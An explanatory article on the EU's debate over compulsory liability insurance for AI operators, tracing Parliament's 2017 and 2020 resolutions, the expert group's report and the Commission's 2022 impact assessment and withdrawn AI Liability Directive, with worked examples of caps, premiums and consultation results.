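# The European Union's debate over compulsory AI liability insurance

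## Liability, compulsory insurance and how the EU came to discuss them for AI

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a European Union (EU) law requiring operators of high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) systems to carry liability insurance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded in September 2022 by proposing an AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, but it did not require insurance and included only a commitment to revisit the question in a later review. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which also ended the commitment to reconsider compulsory insurance.

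### Three claims from one accident

Liability insurance pays only where somebody is liable, so it depends on the liability rules. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which compares the options open to the Commission before its 2022 proposal, illustrates those rules with a traffic accident. The injured person may have parallel claims against the driver whose fault caused the crash, the vehicle's owner and, if the vehicle had a defect, its manufacturer.

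The claim against the driver rests on fault-based liability, so it succeeds only if the driver acted wrongly. The victim normally has to prove the damage, the fault and the causal link between them, though a few member states presume fault once the victim has proved the other two. Fault-based liability is the broadest route to compensation. Private persons, businesses and public bodies can all use it against any kind of wrongdoer, and depending on national law it can cover lost profits, discrimination, or pain and suffering.

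The victim's claim against the car's owner rests on strict liability, which makes people liable for harm from a risk they control or benefit from, even if they were not at fault. The victim only has to show that the risk materialised, for example that the car was involved in the accident. Strict liability applies more narrowly than fault-based liability, however. National laws attach it to particular things such as motor vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants, though some extend it to dangerous activities or objects more generally.

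Product liability makes the manufacturer, and some others in the supply chain, liable for harm caused by a defective product. The victim need not prove fault but must prove the defect and its link to the damage. The 1985 Product Liability Directive, the law in force when the Commission's staff wrote, let only individuals claim, for death, injury or more than €500 of damage to consumer property. A manufacturer's liability ended ten years after the product went into circulation. A revised directive of 2024 extends product liability to software.

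AI makes liability harder to prove, especially when the claim is based on fault. The same assessment gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous cleaning robot that injures somebody. The cause might be a supervisor who ignored a distress signal, flawed training data, an update that nobody installed, use in conditions that the robot's instructions ruled out, or interference by a hacker. Different people are responsible for each of these, and the system may be too opaque for the victim to show which of them caused the injury. The staff knew of no court case in which this problem had yet arisen.

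### What a duty to insure adds

A person who wins a liability claim may still go unpaid, because a court can hold a small firm liable for more money than it has. Compulsory liability insurance is a legal duty to hold insurance that pays the compensation the insured person owes to people they harm. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the Commission, gives protection against insolvency as the usual justification for such duties.

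Economists stress that the premium makes a firm bear the costs of its own activity, a point the group also mentions. Suppose a firm with €100,000 in assets runs a machine that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing €5 million of harm. The expected harm is €5,000 a year, but the firm can lose no more than its €100,000, so its own expected loss is only €100. A precaution that costs €1,000 a year and halves the danger would reduce the expected harm by €2,500 but the firm's expected loss by only €50, so the firm will not buy it. An insurer that had to cover the full €5 million would charge more than €5,000 a year. If it took more than €1,000 off the premium for the safer machine, the firm would save money by buying the precaution. This assumes that the insurer knows roughly how likely the harm is.

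Insurance can also speed up payment, because insurers have funds and claims staff and the law can set them a deadline. This benefit depends more on the rules surrounding the policy than on the policy itself. The expert group warned that claims involving many parties and many kinds of cover can have high administrative costs and be slow to process.

A duty to insure does not give victims a claim they otherwise lack. If the victim of the cleaning robot has to prove fault and cannot, neither the operator nor its insurer owes anything. The expert group therefore held that compulsory insurance cannot replace clear liability rules. Insurers need those rules too, because after paying a victim they will want to recover the money from others who are liable, such as a manufacturer. They do this by taking over the victim's claim, which lawyers call subrogation.

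### The motor insurance model

Parliament had motor insurance in mind as a model when it requested liability rules for AI. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) compares the operator of an AI system with the owner of a car, and its call for compulsory insurance refers to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009), the EU's motor insurance law.

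That directive, as amended in 2021, begins by requiring each member state to ensure that insurance covers civil liability for the use of vehicles based in its territory. National law still determines who is liable, as the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Civil liability insurance for motor vehicles*, points out. Most member states hold the registered keeper strictly liable, according to a note in the European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that EU Monitor reproduces.

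The rest of the directive helps victims, such as an injured pedestrian, claim on the compulsory insurance. Every member state has an information centre responsible for a register that links number plates to insurance policies, and for seven years after an accident the pedestrian can find out from the centre who the insurer is. The pedestrian can then claim directly against that insurer. Within three months the insurer must make a reasoned offer or, if it denies liability or the damages are not yet clear, give a reasoned reply. It cannot make the victim bear an excess or refuse the claim because the driver had no licence or the car breached technical safety requirements.

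Minimum sums keep the cover from being nominal. They are €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per injured person for personal injury, and €1.3 million per accident for property damage. The Commission must review them against inflation every five years, and the first five-year period ends on 22 December 2026.

If a driver is uninsured or drives off unidentified, a national guarantee body pays the victim, generally up to at least the same minimum sums. It may not require the victim to show first that the liable person cannot or will not pay. The 2021 amendment added a similar safeguard for cases where the insurer goes bankrupt. The Commission had identified that gap in a 2017 evaluation but otherwise found the directive working well, according to the amendment's preamble on EUR-Lex.

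It is not obvious how far the analogy with cars extends to AI. A car has a number plate, a registered keeper and a long record of claims from similar cars, but an AI service running on a remote server may have none of these. The analogy is becoming weaker even for cars. The expert group observed that the owner of an autonomous vehicle still chooses when and where to travel, while algorithms from the producer or its suppliers determine the route and speed. The producer may then be the better party to hold liable. A duty to insure must specify who takes out the policy, and the European texts of 2017 to 2020 differed on who that should be.

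### Who makes EU law

Parliament could not turn its request into law by itself. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, then amend and adopt it. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament request a proposal. The Commission can decline but must give its reasons. Parliament used the article in 2017 to ask for a directive, which each member state has to write into its own law, and in 2020 to ask for a regulation, which applies directly. The 2020 request included a complete draft text, which the Commission was also free to reject.

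The AI Act, a regulation that the EU adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets safety, documentation and oversight requirements for others, with the strictest for systems it classes as high-risk. It leaves the compensation of injured people to liability law. In the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses one professionally. The Commission's 2022 papers call the deployer the "user". Parliament's 2020 text instead uses the term "operator" for whoever controls the risk of running the system. It also defines high-risk differently, based on a system's potential, when running autonomously, to harm people at random and beyond what they could reasonably expect.

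### From robots to AI, 2017–2019

Compulsory insurance first came up in this debate in relation to robots. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament started from the concern that the ordinary rules may not identify anyone who has to pay if a robot learns from its own experience and takes its own decisions. Parliament called obligatory insurance, as with cars, "a possible solution". But motor insurance covers the acts and failures of human drivers, whereas Parliament thought insurance for robots would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

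Parliament then gave the Commission a list of designs to study. Producers or owners of certain categories of robot might have to take out insurance. A compensation fund might cover harm that no policy covered, and it might also limit the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into it. There could be one fund for all smart autonomous robots or one for each category, and contributors could pay once, when the robot went on sale, or throughout its life. Anyone dealing with a robot could use its number in an EU register to find out which fund stood behind it, as a number plate can be used to trace a car's insurer. The last option was a legal status of "electronic person", under which the most sophisticated robots would be responsible for compensating for damage they caused.

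The resolution is inconsistent about how firmly Parliament wanted compulsory insurance. The main text lists it as one option for the Commission to explore, but the annex says an obligatory scheme "should be established", possibly with the duty to insure falling on the producer, and with a fund to supplement it. Parliament also asked the Commission to decide whether the insurance should cover strict liability or liability under a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person best able to minimise the risk. Parliament's definition of a smart robot required at least some physical form, so the scheme did not cover software on its own.

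MEPs do not seem to have split over insurance. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) presented the insurance scheme and the fund as protection for victims of driverless cars. The complaint it reported came from Mady Delvaux, who had steered the text through Parliament, and was that the majority had refused to address job losses.

The expert group, which published its report on 21 November 2019, was much more careful. It recommended strict liability for operators of technology that is used in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. It considered compulsory insurance more suitable the more frequent or severe the potential harm, and the less able the operator is to compensate victims individually. A small firm might therefore have to insure a dangerous machine that a large company with ample funds could run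 without compulsory cover.

The group also refused to make insurance compulsory for an activity automatically, mainly because this could block new technologies. Insurers traditionally price risks from past claims, and a new technology has few, so the market may offer no cover. If the law still requires proof of insurance, nobody can lawfully deploy the technology. The group mentioned two partial remedies, capping liability and allowing some other financial security in place of a policy. It added that catastrophic losses may not be fully insurable and may need a partnership with the state, as with nuclear power plants in the United States.

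Under those conditions, the group thought compulsory cover could be advisable for certain technologies that pose highly significant risks. It cited insurance specialists who consider compulsory cover most suitable for transport, hazardous activities, some professions, and industries with a high potential for injury or environmental damage. Where risks resemble those of road traffic, the group would let victims claim directly against the insurer. Wherever insurance was compulsory, it wanted a fund to compensate for harm from unidentified or uninsured technology, modelled on the motor directive's guarantee body. It saw no need for electronic persons. The group drew on experience with motor traffic and on general legal and economic writing about insurance, and it did not estimate what AI cover would cost.

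Eleven months later, Parliament made the operator the policyholder and extended the insurance duty to every operator of a listed high-risk system, whether or not it could pay compensation from its own funds.

### Main steps, 2017 to December 2026

- **16 February 2017:** Parliament adopts its robotics resolution, with obligatory insurance and a compensation fund among its recommendations.
- **21 November 2019:** The expert group publishes its report and supports compulsory insurance only under conditions.
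- **19 February 2020:** The Commission publishes a White Paper on AI and a report on AI safety and liability.
- **20 October 2020:** Parliament requests a regulation with an insurance duty for operators of high-risk AI systems.
- **21 April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act and announces liability measures for 2022.
- **28 September 2022:** The Commission proposes the AI Liability Directive, without an insurance duty, and a revised Product Liability Directive.
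- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **23 October 2024:** Parliament and the Council sign the revised Product Liability Directive.
- **11 February 2025:** The Commission announces that it will withdraw the AI Liability Directive.
- **October 2025:** The Commission formally withdraws it.
- **9 December 2026:** Deadline for member states to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law.

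## How Parliament's 2020 insurance duty would have worked

The European Parliament adopted its resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Axel Voss, the rapporteur, or MEP in charge of the text, had published a first draft in May. The annex to the resolution set out the regulation that Parliament wanted from the Commission. It had fifteen articles, preceded by recitals, which are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. The duty to insure is in Article 4(4) and applies only to people whom the earlier provisions make liable.

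### Who would be liable

The draft regulation covers claims against two kinds of operator, and one system can have both. The frontend operator, such as a company that sends out delivery robots, has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from running it. The backend operator, such as a software firm that keeps updating the robots' navigation, continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. Neither definition is limited to businesses, and recital 18 mentions operators who are "mere consumers".

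Parliament chose the operator because operators control a risk much as car owners do and are often the first people a victim can identify. Voss's May draft, which the European Parliament published for its legal affairs committee, had compared them with the owner of "a car or pet". It covered only the person who decides to use the system and left backend operators to the rules for producers. Parliament removed the comparison with pet owners and added backend operators, reasoning that whoever writes the updates may control the danger more than whoever switches the machine on. That is a good reason to include the software firm, but it also weakens the comparison between the company using the robots and a car owner.

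Article 3(c) defines a system as high-risk if, when running autonomously, it has a significant potential to harm people "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". How significant the potential is depends on how severe and likely the harm is, how autonomous the system is, and how and where people use it. Parliament used "random" mainly to mean that nobody can identify most of the potential victims in advance. Recital 13 contrasts people on a public square with patients who have consented to surgery, so a surgical robot might fall outside the category however dangerous it was.

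The strict rules would have applied only to systems listed in an annex, even if others met the definition. The Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months and could have amended it. Voss had filled in five entries: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, "autonomous robots" and autonomous cleaning devices for public places. The European Parliament left the list blank, so nobody would have had to insure anything until entries were added.

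The operator of a listed system is strictly liable under Article 4. It cannot avoid liability by showing that it took due care or that the system acted autonomously. The only general exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that the operator could not have prevented. The operator owes less compensation if the victim contributed to the accident, and none if the victim was solely to blame.

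Operators of unlisted systems would have had no duty to insure. They would have been liable only for fault, which the law would have presumed unless they disproved it. Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this would force some member states to roll back tort rules that treat victims more generously. Recital 17 makes an exception for stricter national laws, but Article 8, which would have been the binding rule, does not. Wagner also objects that strict liability for high-risk AI would split existing national strict liability regimes. For example, a robot steered by AI could come under the EU rules while a remote-controlled one doing the same job stayed under national law.

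The main text of the resolution contains a further rule that the draft articles omit. If an unlisted system repeatedly caused serious harm, its operator would become strictly liable, and a later decision to list the system would apply retroactively from the first proven serious incident. The operator could then owe compensation under strict liability for an accident it had no duty to insure against. To address this, Parliament said in recital 22 that special compensation funds "could" cover systems not yet classified.

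### Two duties to insure

Article 4(4) requires the frontend operator to have liability insurance for the system's operations and the backend operator to have business or product liability insurance for its services. Both policies must be adequate to cover the compensation that the regulation provides. Existing cover counts if it meets the same standard, so a driverless car with sufficient motor insurance would not need a second policy. Parliament also accepted "existing voluntary corporate insurance funds". It did not define the phrase, which presumably refers to money that companies set aside to insure themselves.

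The backend operator's duty to insure is hard to reconcile with product liability law. If a backend operator is also the producer, the Product Liability Directive applies to it instead, and Article 3(d) removes it from the definition of "operator". Yet Article 4(4) requires "the backend operator" to insure, without excepting producers. Read literally, it would oblige the producer to buy cover for compensation it does not owe under the regulation. Wagner thinks the whole concept of a backend operator creates needless friction with the directive. Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, finds that Parliament did not conclusively settle what manufacturers are responsible for.

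### What five injured people would receive

Suppose a company's delivery robot, of a type on the high-risk list, drives into a bus queue and injures five people. Each has €800,000 of recoverable loss. For an injury, Article 6 lists medical costs, lost earnings and the cost of increased needs, but not pain and suffering. If a victim dies, the operator also owes funeral costs and maintenance for dependants, including an unborn child.

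The five have to show that the robot caused their injuries, but not that anybody was at fault. Their losses total €4 million. Article 5 caps compensation for death or injury at €2 million and reduces each payment proportionally when the combined compensation for victims of the same operation exceeds the cap. Each therefore receives €400,000, half of their loss. A separate cap of €1 million applies to property damage and to significant immaterial harm, which counts only if it leads to a verifiable economic loss.

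This calculation treats the €2 million as a limit for the whole accident, but the wording leaves some doubt about that. Voss's draft clearly set total limits per event of €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property. Parliament lowered the figures and rewrote Article 5(1) to refer to "an affected person", while recital 16 describes the ceiling as applying to a single person's harm. But Parliament kept the pro-rata rule in Article 5(2), which still refers to "maximum total amounts" and makes little sense unless the cap covers everybody. If the cap applied per person, all five would recover in full and the insurer would owe €4 million. An insurer would need to know which reading was right before setting a premium.

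Article 6(2) also ties compensation for non-fatal injuries to the €1 million cap for property. This wording, carried over from the May draft, looks like a mistake. Read literally, it would leave each victim with €200,000.

If the €2 million cap applies to the whole accident, it is low. It is less than a third of the €6.45 million per accident that EU motor insurance may have to cover. Under Voss's original cap, the five would have received full compensation.

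For the missing €400,000 each, the victims would have to look elsewhere:

- **The manufacturer:** They can bring a product liability claim if they can prove that the robot was defective.
- **The robot company, on another legal basis:** Article 2(3) preserves claims under contract and under labour, consumer, environmental and anti-discrimination law. These might help a victim who was waiting for a parcel or who worked for the company.
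- **Another wrongdoer:** They can sue a hacker who took over the robot, for instance, under national fault-based law.
- **A national fund:** Recital 22 encourages member states to set up temporary funds when collective damage far exceeds the caps, but it does not require them to.

A victim who could prove that the company was careless might expect to sue it for the rest under ordinary fault-based law. Article 2(3) does not mention such claims, so it is unclear whether the regulation would have preserved them.

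Once the company's insurer has paid the €2 million, Article 12(4) gives it the victims' claims against anyone else liable for the same damage, up to that amount. The insurer could pursue the manufacturer, though it would have to prove the defect, as the victims would. It could also pursue the software firm if that firm was liable as a backend operator. Operators are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can demand the whole sum from any one of them. The operators then share the cost according to how much control each had over the risk.

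The victims and the insurer might compete for the same money. For example, a manufacturer might owe €2 million to the insurer and €2 million to the victims but have only €1 million in total. Article 12(2) protects victims in a similar situation by barring an operator that has paid more than its share from pursuing the other operators to the victims' disadvantage. Article 12(4) does not repeat that protection for claims taken over by an insurer.

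### If the operator has no policy

Voss described the duty as comparable to the one for motor vehicles, but the draft articles contain few of the rules that protect victims under motor insurance. They give the five victims no direct claim against the insurer. If the robot company went bankrupt, or its insurer refused to pay because the company had skipped a software update, they would depend on whatever national insurance law offered them. The version the Commission considered in 2022 did include a direct claim.

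The articles also set no penalty for operating without insurance and do not require any authority to check. No standing guarantee fund would pay when an operator has no policy. A small firm with few assets would therefore still have little reason to buy cover, although a duty to insure matters most for such firms. Negotiators could easily have filled some of these gaps by using the motor insurance directive as a model, but a guarantee fund needs contributors, and Parliament did not propose any.

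Victims could have brought injury claims for 30 years after the harm, but Article 4(4) does not specify whether a policy must cover a claim made decades after the policy expired.

### Would anyone have sold the cover?

In the May draft, Voss had predicted that insurers would develop "a fitting solution" if AI needed a new type of cover. He called publicly funded compensation an unnecessary burden on taxpayers and warned against using hypothetical scenarios to lobby for it.

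By October, Parliament had lost most of that confidence in the market. It now thought that the lack of data on AI risks made it hard for insurers to design products. It feared that a market left to itself would offer one-size-fits-all policies at disproportionately high premiums, and that operators would buy the cheapest policy instead of the best. It also said that uncertainty should not make premiums so high that they obstruct research and innovation. Parliament asked the Commission to work with insurers on affordable cover, but it still rejected a publicly funded EU compensation mechanism, which Voss had opposed on the grounds that the market would provide cover. The draft contains no exception for an operator who looks for a policy and cannot find one.

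Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, give the fullest criticism of this part of the scheme. Like the expert group, they warn that insurers lack the data to price new risks, and they add that an insurer may charge extra for its own uncertainty. Immaterial harm makes pricing even harder. Their example is alleged discrimination by an online advertising system, which is much harder to predict than a collision. They argue that in these conditions a duty to insure would turn insurers into de facto licensors of AI.

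Faure and Li would require operators to prove that they can pay, whether through insurance or through alternatives such as bank guarantees, bonds or reserves. International conventions on nuclear liability and EU law on carbon storage already allow such alternatives. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and paid out of its own resources. Shipowners pool their liabilities in mutual associations, whose members have reason to watch one another's conduct. Faure and Li's claim that Parliament allowed only insurance is slightly unfair given the clause on corporate insurance funds, but that clause would not have helped a start-up with a bank guarantee.

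They also think Parliament should have tied the duty to the risk of insolvency, which a high-risk system does not always create. Their example is recruitment software, which the Commission's AI Act proposal classed as high-risk although it is unlikely to bankrupt anyone. The example is weaker against Parliament's own definition of high risk, which centres on unpredictable harm to strangers and is closer to the accidents that do ruin small firms. The objection is stronger for large companies, which could pay all five victims of the robot from their own funds.

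Faure and Li point out that a legislature can cap the compulsory insurance cover without capping liability. The insurer would still know the most it could lose. The five victims would each get €400,000 from the insurer and could then claim the remainder from the robot company, up to the value of its assets. Capping liability as well seems only to protect the operator.

### One policy or two

Most academic disagreement with Parliament concerns how many people must insure. Faure and Li argue that separate policies for everyone who might be liable add unnecessary costs. They would attach one policy to the activity, let the victim claim on it directly, and leave the insurer to recover money from the other liable parties.

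Bertolini reached a similar view in work on liability. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), which Bertolini wrote for the legal affairs committee three months before the vote, recommended strict liability for whichever party can best control and manage the risk. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, again proposes strict liability for high-risk systems, but places it on a single operator instead of the two in Parliament's draft. The later study borrows the draft's definition of an operator as whoever controls the system and benefits from it. With only one defendant, victims would not have to work out which of several firms caused the harm, and Bertolini expects the operator to manage the cost through insurance and prices.

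Parliament itself had come close to the same idea in Recital 22, where it called for an investigation into "linking insurance to the product and not to the responsible person". Under such a scheme, each delivery robot would carry one policy, regardless of who wrote its software. Article 4(4) instead links insurance to the responsible person, and Parliament did not explain how the two provisions fit together.

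## Why the Commission left the duty out in 2022

In the impact assessment for its 2022 proposal, the European Commission accepted that compulsory insurance would give victims a cheaper, faster and easier route to compensation and protect them if the liable firm went bankrupt. But its staff thought it was too early to make insurance compulsory.

### The three options

Option 1 was to help victims prove fault-based claims. Courts could order a company to disclose records that the AI Act required it to keep. If the company had broken one of the Act's safety rules, the court could presume that the breach had caused the damage. Victims would no longer have to explain what had happened inside the system. The company could rebut these presumptions.

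The staff rejected the general presumption of fault in Parliament's draft because it would treat victims of AI better than victims of other technologies. They also noted that 54 of the 86 businesses and business associations that answered the question opposed shifting the burden of proof.

Option 2 added strict liability for professional operators of certain highly autonomous systems. An annex would list the systems, and the Commission could update it. Drones and vehicles that might injure bystanders were candidates, but a stationary robot in a closed area probably was not. The EU could also oblige these operators to insure. Victims could then claim directly against the insurer, and the insurer could recover the money from anyone else who was liable. Cars and drones above 20 kg already had to be insured and would not need a second policy, so the new duty would have mattered mainly for machines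 such as delivery robots, large cleaning robots and lighter drones.

Option 3, the "staged approach", was to adopt option 1 immediately and review the need for strict liability and compulsory insurance later. The staff had already discarded strict liability for every use of AI, partly because they doubted that insurers could cover such a wide range of risks.

### The case for waiting

The staff objected to option 2 mainly because they could not yet define the systems precisely enough. A duty to insure is a condition for entering the market, so a company must know before it launches a product whether it needs a policy. Most of the systems that might belong on the list were not yet on sale, and the staff did not know where these systems would operate, who would supervise them or which safety rules would apply.

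This is a good argument against a broad category, but a weaker one against a list of particular machines. The staff gave the example of a Belgian company that wanted to use self-driving robots the size of a small car to clean public spaces in four neighbouring countries. They wrote that option 2 could make the company's liability clear in all those countries and help insurers price the risk. The Commission could have started by listing one or two such machines and added others later.

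Insurers also lacked accident data. The staff expected a duty to raise premiums for a time, because it would limit insurers' freedom to exclude risks or restrict cover while they were still unsure how to price those risks. More data would be available by the time of the review. But in discussing option 1, the staff also wrote that a competitive market for AI liability cover could "safely be expected" and that the shortage of data would ease quickly. If that was right, the shortage was a reason to delay the duty by a few years, but not to doubt that it could work.

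The staff were also unsure that option 2 was necessary, because EU law should go no further than it needs to and making claims easier to prove might be enough to close the gaps in compensation. But being able to prove a claim does not help a victim if the defendant has no money. The staff considered compulsory insurance only as an addition to strict liability, so they never examined whether some operators should have to insure their fault-based liability.

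The Commission expected many firms to insure voluntarily. It cited a 2018 Ernst & Young study, which found that around 80% of manufacturers held liability insurance, but acknowledged that the rate might differ among operators. It offered little more on the risk of insolvency than a footnote citing two articles about why robotics companies fail.

### What the consultation showed

Business opposition was the other reason for waiting. The Commission held a public consultation between October 2021 and January 2022 and received 233 responses to its questions on AI. It asked about strict liability under minimum harmonisation, which would let member states keep stricter national rules, and under full harmonisation, which would not. Respondents could support both.

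| Respondents | For minimum harmonisation | For full harmonisation |
|---|---|---|
| EU citizens | 47 of 88 (54%) | 68 of 88 (77%) |
| NGOs and research institutions | 19 of 26 (73%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Consumer organisations | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Businesses and business associations | 12 of 84 (14%) | 28 of 84 (33%) |

Of the 84 businesses, 59 opposed minimum harmonisation, which the Commission had built into all three options, while 35 opposed full harmonisation. Small firms were more favourable, and nearly all of the nine that answered individually supported strict liability, but nine is too few to conclude much from.

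None of these figures measures support for compulsory insurance. The staff reported only that citizens, NGOs and research institutions tended to agree with a duty to insure and that businesses tended to disagree. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) went further, stating that citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions had advocated strict liability coupled with mandatory insurance. This looks like an overstatement for consumer organisations, which split four to three even on minimum harmonisation of strict liability.

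One clear result of the consultation was that 64% of respondents agreed that insurance could ensure compensation for victims, while only 5% disagreed. But respondents could agree with this without wanting insurance to be compulsory. The staff also claimed that businesses' answers pointed "clearly" to option 3, although the Commission had not offered respondents that option.

Most national governments had not taken a position. Those that commented on insurance at a workshop in February 2022 thought the EU should consider a duty to insure if it introduced strict liability, but should first check whether insurers offered the cover.

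### What the duty would have cost

The staff estimated how much each option would add to the liability insurance premiums that people and companies in the EU pay each year:

| Option | Assumed rise in the relevant AI premiums | Extra premiums per year |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1, and the first stage of option 3 | 15% | €5.35–16.1 million |
| Option 2 without a duty to insure | 25% | €8.89–26.82 million |
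| Option 2 with a duty to insure | 35% | €12.44–37.57 million |

The duty itself would have cost about €3.6 million to €10.8 million a year, the difference between the last two rows. General liability premiums came to €42 billion in 2019, a figure that still included the United Kingdom. The duty would have added at most about 26 cents to every €1,000 of premiums.

An annex to the assessment explains the method. For the high estimate with a duty to insure, the calculation runs as follows:

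1. The EU's AI market was worth €10.737 billion in 2020, about 0.077% of an economy of €14 trillion. The same share of €42 billion in premiums is €32.21 million.
2. Insurers would charge extra while data were scarce, so the staff doubled the figure to €64.42 million.
3. They kept only a third, €21.47 million, because many AI activities carry little risk or already fall under strict liability.
4. A 35% rise in that amount is €7.51 million.
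5. They multiplied by five to allow for the growth of the AI market by 2025, which gives €37.57 million.

The main text omits the figures for the doubling, the reduction to a third and the multiplication by five. It gives AI-related premiums of €10.57–32.21 million and a 15% rise for option 1. Those figures would produce an increase of only €1.6–4.8 million, not the printed €5.35–16.1 million. The annex gives the low premium figure as €10.67 million, which fits the results better. It also misprints AI's share of the economy as roughly a tenth of its true value, but this error does not affect the euro amounts.

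The assumed percentages matter more than these slips. The staff gave reasons why a duty would raise premiums further, but no data showing that the rise would be 35% rather than, say, 60%. Even if option 2 with a duty doubled the relevant premiums, though, the extra cost would be only about €36–107 million a year, at most roughly 0.25% of the €42 billion.

The cost to individual firms could still be high, because the duty would have covered only a few kinds of machine and the calculation does not include the number of operators. If 1,000 operators shared the €10.8 million equally, each would pay €10,800, which would be a minor expense for a large logistics company but might be a significant one for a start-up with three robots. The method also assumes that insurers would sell the cover.

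### A margin of three points

The staff scored each option from −5 to +5 on six criteria. Options 1 and 3 received 4 on every criterion, for a total of 24. Option 2 received 21 because it scored 3 on legal certainty, coherence and proportionality. It lost a point on legal certainty because the systems were hard to define. It lost another on coherence, mainly because strict liability might apply to a machine run by AI but not to an ordinary machine doing the same job, and a third on proportionality because the need was unproven.

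Even this small margin is slightly uncertain, because the annex gives option 2 a 3 for efficiency while the summary tables give it a 4. With a 3, its total would be 20 and it would lose on four criteria. All three options received a 4 for compensation of victims, although the staff thought option 2 might be more effective. Raising that score to 5 would have increased option 2's total in the summary tables from 21 to only 22. The staff also tested other weightings, but these could not change the ranking because option 2 did not score higher than the others on any criterion.

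The scores also don't show how much the insurance duty counted against Option 2, because the option received a single set of marks whether or not it included the duty.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had raised this problem in April 2022. In the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), the Board approved the draft with reservations but found "significant shortcomings" and wrote that the insurance element "should be explicitly analysed". It added that options 1 and 3 appeared identical, since the Commission could review either once it had better evidence, and that any difference in their scores would lack credibility.

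The staff gave options 1 and 3 equal scores. They explained that an ordinary evaluation looks back at how adopted rules have worked, whereas the review in option 3 would look ahead to rules the EU had not yet adopted. They also explained more about insurance but still did not score it separately. Because the scores were tied, they called the choice a political decision. They preferred option 3 because it took up more of Parliament's request and did more to meet the wishes of citizens and NGOs. The promise to reconsider compulsory insurance was thus part of a political compromise.

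The Board was also sceptical of the economic estimates. Deloitte, the consultancy that had studied the economics for the Commission, had not modelled easier proof on its own, because both of its relevant packages combined it with strict liability. The staff used that work to estimate that their preferred option would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. They argued that most of the benefit came from legal certainty, which easier proof would also provide. Deloitte had found that the savings from a package like option 2 would outweigh its moderate compliance costs. The economic evidence was therefore not a strong reason to reject option 2.

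### The insurers' objections

Insurance Europe, which represents the European insurance industry, opposed compulsory cover in a paper on the Commission's proposal. It argued that such schemes work only where the risks are similar and the market has enough data, competition, willing insurers and reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. It said AI met none of these conditions. It also warned that a duty could raise premiums, and that authorities would struggle to identify who had to insure because AI had no equivalent of a vehicle register. It added that policyholders might take fewer precautions if they expected the insurer to pay anyway.

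The point about variety is convincing for AI as a whole, which includes both recruitment software and surgical robots, but less so against option 2, whose list could have been limited to a few kinds of machine. A short list would cover fewer machines, though, and so give insurers fewer claims to learn from.

The staff replied that the shortage of data was temporary. The AI Act's safety and documentation rules would help insurers assess risks, and Munich Re and others were already developing insurance policies for AI. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, insurers could also recover from manufacturers some of what they paid out.

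Insurance Europe's evidence to the consultation weakens its argument about data. It told the Commission that general liability policies, "sold on an all-risks basis", generally covered material damage caused by AI, so insurers were already accepting some of this risk. They could still have reason to oppose a duty. In a general policy, AI may be a small part of the customer's business, and the insurer can exclude the uses that worry it. A duty might force it to cover those uses. Insurance Europe also predicted that a duty would remove AI from existing policies and make insurers create separate products. The law could reduce that problem by accepting existing policies with adequate cover, as Parliament's draft did. But if most operators already have such policies, fewer victims need the duty.

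The lack of a register is a more practical difficulty. The staff suggested presuming that the operator was the professional in whose name the product was registered, and this presumption would work only with a register.

The objection about precautions also applies to voluntary insurance, since any policyholder may become careless. Insurers normally respond by charging careless customers more, making them pay part of each loss or refusing some claims. A duty to insure worsens the problem only if it prevents these responses. The staff acknowledged that a duty would limit exclusions, but the law could still let insurers vary their prices. Going without insurance can also make a firm with few assets careless.

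Insurance Europe expected compulsory cover to become harder as more kinds of AI came onto the market, whereas the staff expected it to become easier as accident data accumulated. Both could be right, since AI as a whole may become more varied while insurers learn a great deal about delivery robots. That would be a reason to limit the duty to particular machines.

### What the Commission proposed

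The proposed directive followed option 3. It applied only to fault-based claims outside contracts and did not make anybody strictly liable. Article 3 allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about a system that the AI Act classed as high-risk, if the victim had shown that the claim was plausible. If a defendant in a damages claim refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

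Under Article 4, a court would presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if the fault had probably influenced it. The victim still had to establish the fault, which could include one presumed under Article 3, and show that the output or failure had caused the damage. For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. Insurance Europe feared that the vague thresholds in these rules would encourage litigation and deter insurers from providing cover.

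Insurance appeared only in Article 5, the review clause. The clause required the Commission to report on how well Articles 3 and 4 were working, and to evaluate whether strict liability was appropriate for claims against operators of certain AI systems, where other EU rules did not already provide for it. The Commission also had to consider "the need for insurance coverage" and the effect on the roll-out of AI, especially by small and medium-sized firms.

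The directive gave member states two years after it entered into force to write it into national law, and the report was due five years after that deadline. If the directive had entered into force at the start of 2025, the Commission would have had until the start of 2032 to deliver the report.

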